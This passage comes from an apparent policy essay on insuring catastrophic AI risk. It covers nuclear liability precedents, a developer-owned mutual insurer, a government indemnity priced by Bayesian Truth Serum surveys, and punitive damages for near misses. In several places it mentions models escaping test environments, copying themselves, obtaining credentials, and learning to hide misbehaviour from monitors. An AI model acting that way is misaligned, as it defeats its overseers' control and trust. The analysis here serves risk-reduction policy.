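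The government's role used to be more definite. In 1957 it promised $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. The federal share shrank as the industry's share grew, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). The federal share reached zero for large reactors in November 1982, when the 80th received its licence.

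Private insurers have paid all the losses and expenses so far. Arceneaux and colleagues count about $522 million from 1957 to 2018, across 243 alleged incidents, some of them under policies the Act did not require. Three Mile Island accounts for $71 million of that total. No accident has cost enough to draw on the second layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay.

Critics say the Price-Anderson Act subsidizes nuclear operators by capping their liability for an accident at $16.3 billion. That would cover about 8% of the damage from the Fukushima accident in Japan, which exceeded $200 billion. Supporters reply that without the Act, victims might get less money and get it later.

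Nuclear insurers also sell cover without much claims data. They put about three-quarters of most premiums into a reserve and refund part of it ten years later, depending on the industry's claims. By 2018 they had refunded $782 million. An AI insurer could likewise charge high premiums while the risk was uncertain and refund part of them if the losses never came.

Some evidence suggests that these insurers judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage once in 400 reactor-years. The government's estimate was once in 20,000, and a later study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also include charges for capital and uncertainty, so the insurers may have thought the risk was much lower than their prices implied, and the inferred figure may have been more accurate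 partly because they priced cautiously.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

American commercial reactors come in two basic types, and most have run for decades. An inspector can check the same pumps every year, whereas a frontier developer may replace its best model within months. A reactor accident also starts at a known site, and instruments can track the radiation as it spreads. A model that copies itself could be running in several countries before anyone knows it has escaped.

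Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so all the claims go to one place. Insurers could not separate AI losses as neatly, because AI is part of the software that ordinary businesses use. An exclusion broad enough to avoid arguments over which system caused a loss would leave many of those businesses without cover for everyday mistakes.

AI also has far fewer companies to share the bill. Five frontier developers would have to promise about $3.2 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15.8 billion. The richest could afford that today, but they would have to pay just after an AI disaster, when their sales and share prices might be collapsing. Nuclear power has a milder version of this problem. Japan had shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, and owners with idle reactors would have struggled to pay for someone else's accident.

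### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Trout would require the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including some that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million.

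The developers could then form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they did not, the government would make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would cost the developers more.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Trout and Rune Kvist, argues that a mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. All three work for the AI insurer AIUC. (Trout did the research behind the $2 billion proposal without the company's funding.)

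Nuclear power is again the model for this. Reactor owners insure their own sites through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to Trout, its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from mishaps. The institute can be forceful. In the late 1980s, after regulators had closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty, the institute took its unheeded warnings to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

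An AI mutual could work similarly. It would write standards into its policies, such as a tested way to shut a model down, and send engineers to check that members met them. Trout suggests that developers could lend it some of their staff. After a control incident, engineers from other companies would study the logs and tell all the members what to fix. For example, when one developer discovered that Irregular's test environment had an open internet connection, the mutual could have told the others to check theirs the same day. If the law required cover, a developer that ignored the mutual could lose its right to operate.

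The main doubt is whether rivals would cooperate this closely. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions in the 1980s, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. An AI developer would reveal to competitors how it trains and tests unreleased models. Many of America's largest law firms compete fiercely and still share mutual insurers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), which is partly reassuring. But a visiting engineer could learn more from a developer's logs than a lawyer could from a rival's negligence claim. The mutual would probably need permanent staff who could not return to a competitor for some time, and an exemption from competition law if its standards delayed anyone's products.

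Trout would bar developers from insuring themselves through captives (insurers they own), partly because the largest companies would choose that option, which is cheap and lets them keep their secrets. A captive would share its parent's optimism about the parent's models and its hurry to release them, and smaller developers would have nobody to pool with. Trout is right that captives would do little to prevent losses, but a captive could still help victims if the law made it hold its money separately, out of reach of the parent's other creditors.

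### Whether five companies can pool a risk

Suppose the mutual has five members, each with an independent 1% chance per year of a $2 billion claim. The expected cost is $100 million a year, or $20 million per member. The standard deviation is about $445 million, which is more than four times the expected cost, compared with less than a fifth for the 10,000 workshops.

Pooling would still help the members, because each would exchange a 1% chance of a $2 billion bill for about a 5% chance of a $400 million bill, which is easier to survive. But if members paid only the expected cost, the mutual would need 20 years to save enough for one claim. To cover an earlier claim, it would have to borrow, buy reinsurance, or have its members pay after the loss, as the reactor owners would.

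Even that benefit depends on the members' losses being independent. If one flaw caused all five members to claim in the same year, the mutual would owe $10 billion and each member would in effect pay its own $2 billion. If only one developer caused a loss and it went bankrupt, the other four would pay $500 million each.

Shipping has a successful pool of only twelve mutual clubs, which together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share claims above $10 million. But each club covers a large fleet, and the clubs jointly buy reinsurance for the biggest losses. Five AI developers would have no comparable spread of risk, so the case for their mutual depends more on inspections than on pooling.

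### A compulsory government indemnity

A $2 billion policy does nothing about a loss of $1 trillion. For that, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government itself promise to pay the damages, and charge developers for the promise before they train a model. The scheme has six steps:

1. The law covers any developer that trains a model above a set amount of "effective compute", which is the amount of calculation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.
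2. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
3. Each year the agency surveys independent experts and the developers themselves about how likely each disaster is for models of various sizes.
4. A scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum determines what each respondent earns for their answers.
5. The agency multiplies the probabilities by the harms and publishes a scale of fees for the year.
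6. A developer pays the fee for each training run, and the agency spends the money on safety research.

For the second step, the agency could use scenario exercises like the Treasury's for terrorism. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) calls for the government to run such exercises for severe AI risks. If the agency valued a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey put the chance of a model of a certain size causing it at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that model would be $100 million.

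Trout acknowledges that no government could pay claims after an existential catastrophe. For those risks, the indemnity is worthless to victims and the fee is in effect a tax on risk. The tax could still be useful, since a developer would have to pay it whether or not anything went wrong.

The fee might not reward careful developers, though. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that nuclear plants paid because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power. Yet Trout's own sample survey question is about "an AI trained on compute x", so two developers using that much compute would pay the same fee even if only one had good safeguards. Charging them different fees would require survey questions about each developer by name, and the outside experts would need to know a great deal about each one's private safeguards.

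Quadratic financing, a matching formula that favours projects with many backers, would allocate the research money. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers give $1 million each, the project gets $9 million, of which the government adds $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million, the government adds nothing. The formula encourages research that several companies want, but it also gives a company a reason to disguise its contribution as coming from several.

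### Paying for honest answers

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can score answers without anyone knowing the truth. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. The first part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

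The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. For each possible answer, the agency multiplies the actual share by ln(the respondent's predicted share / actual share), then adds the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less.

Suppose the agency asks whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. Everyone predicts that 20% will answer yes, but 30% do:

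| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| No | ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high expects more yes answers than a sceptic does, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. The sceptic expects the same of "no". Prelec proved that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

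A 2013 experiment by Ray Weaver and Prelec provides some support. They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. Participants paid by the formula claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the comparison groups did, even when they had a reason to exaggerate.

That tests whether people admit what they don't know. An insurer or a government also needs the answers to be correct, and the formula cannot help with that. The experts in the example would earn the same whether the true chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and they would never receive feedback that might improve their next estimate.

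The assumption that respondents share starting beliefs is also doubtful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussion between worried experts and sceptics, the two groups' estimates stayed more than 160-fold apart, though both groups may well have been honest. An agency might therefore charge $100 million for a training run if its panel were mostly sceptics and $16 billion if it were mostly worried experts, so the choice of respondents would matter more than the scoring rule.

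Repeating the survey creates another difficulty, because its results become easier to predict. The information score rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so Trout would bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey. But the published fees would reveal roughly what the experts had answered the year before. If everyone correctly predicted 30% yes answers, both answers would have an information score of ln(1), or zero, and the formula would no longer reward honesty.

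Developers have their own reasons to lie, because lower estimates of the danger mean lower fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since its answers would still raise its rivals' fees. Large payments for honest answers might outweigh this incentive, and Trout would also make sure that most respondents had no stake in the result.

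The agency could improve the survey by adding questions whose answers can later be checked, such as how many control incidents developers will report next year. It could then give more weight to respondents who answered these accurately. This would reduce the influence of people who were badly wrong about smaller events, though it would not prove that the others were right about catastrophes.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

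In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes setting punitive damages after a smaller accident so that the developer's expected liability before any accident equals the full expected harm.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. The release also carries a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller, related accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the developer's expected liability cover the whole $100 million, a court would award $5 billion ($100 million divided by 1/50) after the smaller accident.

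The developer has $100 billion in assets and can spend $30 million on a precaution that halves both risks. The precaution is worth about $50 million to society. The developer's own calculation depends on what the courts would award:

| Damages after the smaller accident | Developer's expected cost | Saving from the precaution | Is it worth $30 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million in ordinary damages | $1.4 million | $0.7 million | No |
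| Ordinary damages plus $5 billion | $101.4 million | $50.7 million | Yes |
| Ordinary damages plus $180 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | No |

The last row shows how the US Constitution might limit the punitive award. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Nine times the ordinary damages of $20 million is $180 million. Weil's award is 250 times the ordinary damages, and Trout objects that it may be unconstitutional.

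Weil's position has some support in a 1993 case, in which the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against an oil company that had caused $19,000 of harm, partly because its scheme could have caused much more. But in 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, which would include almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe. A civil penalty set by statute might work better, because it would avoid some of these limits.

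Trout also objects that juries would have to estimate how closely an accident was related to a much larger disaster, and their answers would vary widely. A developer might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work. This is a serious problem, but Trout's survey depends on the same unknowable probability. A court would at least have a real incident to examine, with logs and witnesses, although it would see only the cases that victims brought.

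A developer could also try to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a $1 million filter that halved the chance of the smaller accident would save the developer $50 million in expected punitive damages, even if it left the catastrophe just as likely. Weil agrees that this is a danger, and replies that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. If halving the small risk in the cheapest way cut the large risk by only 10%, a court might award one-fifth of the $5 billion. This rule is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate one more number.

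In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that the approach fails for disasters that are unlikely to give warning. A developer that had no serious accident before the disaster would never face the award. Trout's fee avoids this weakness because it is due before training.

### Whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones

Weil's awards and the mutual's inspections both depend on small accidents and catastrophes sharing some causes. Three Mile Island supports this assumption, since it began with ordinary faults and mistakes. A year and a half earlier, a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio and the operators had misread the situation in much the same way, but nobody passed the lesson on in time.

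The oil industry provides contrary evidence. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Fewer people were slipping and falling, but that was little evidence about the risk of an explosion, because handrails and pressure relief systems prevent different accidents.

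AI safeguards also differ in which accidents they prevent:

| Safeguard | Effect on small claims | Effect on the risk of permanent loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated test networks and narrow permissions | Large reduction | Some reduction, until a model can get around them |
| Stopping agents after a fixed number of attempts | Large reduction | Probably little |
| Training away misbehaviour that monitors catch | Large reduction | Uncertain, and it could teach a model to hide |
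| Protecting model weights from copying | Little | Probably a substantial reduction |
| Waiting to train a stronger model | Little at first | Possibly large |

The ratings are judgements, but an insurer that relied only on claims data would probably rank these safeguards in the wrong order for preventing catastrophe. It would give its best discount for the first three and almost nothing for the last two. Training away visible misbehaviour is the most worrying case, because claims could fall while the remaining danger became harder to detect.

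The premise is most plausible for the middle of the ladder. An agent that keeps running for weeks would probably first have to escape a test environment and obtain credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, so preventing those steps should prevent some longer escapes. The premise is least plausible for a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed. A mutual could allow for this by paying for safeguards that don't reduce claims, but its members would have to agree to spend money for reasons other than their insurance costs.

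### Whether insurance makes companies safer

Supporters of insurance can cite cases in which insurers promoted safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer, founded in 1752, encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the crash ratings that American car insurers fund. In both cases, insurers could compare thousands of houses or cars and see which ones cost them money.

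Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff use its record to argue that insurers will struggle to price the risk at any particular AI company. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend mainly on facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. Two firms of the same size would then pay much the same regardless of their security.

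Insurance can reduce what companies learn from a cyberattack. In research with Daniel Woods, based on more than 60 interviews, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often run the response to a breach and discourage investigators from writing a report, in case a court makes the company hand it over. The insurer then pays the claim without finding out exactly what went wrong. An AI insurer that let lawyers control its investigations would lose the evidence it most needed.

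Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their total risk well. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4% of premiums. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and fell again after insurers raised their prices. These figures show that the business was profitable, but they don't show whether customers had fewer break-ins. Insurers could have made the same profit by raising premiums and adding exclusions, and Trout acknowledges that exclusions helped.

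Cyber insurers have made some useful demands, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that crude premiums can reduce risky activity by making it more expensive. That may work for a small firm deciding whether to use an agent, but a frontier developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing is unlikely to slow down over a $200 million premium (10% of a $2 billion limit).

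The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan used to run a public fund that paid to clean up leaks and charged careful and careless owners the same. It then closed the fund to new claims, and owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old, leak-prone tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared Michigan with a neighbouring state that kept its fund, and estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

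Tank insurers knew each tank's age and material, and they had records of thousands of leaks. Insurers of ordinary AI agents may eventually have similar data, including the agents' permissions and logs. A mutual of five frontier developers would have no such record of claims and no other group to compare itself with, so it could inspect its members for decades without learning whether it had prevented a catastrophe.
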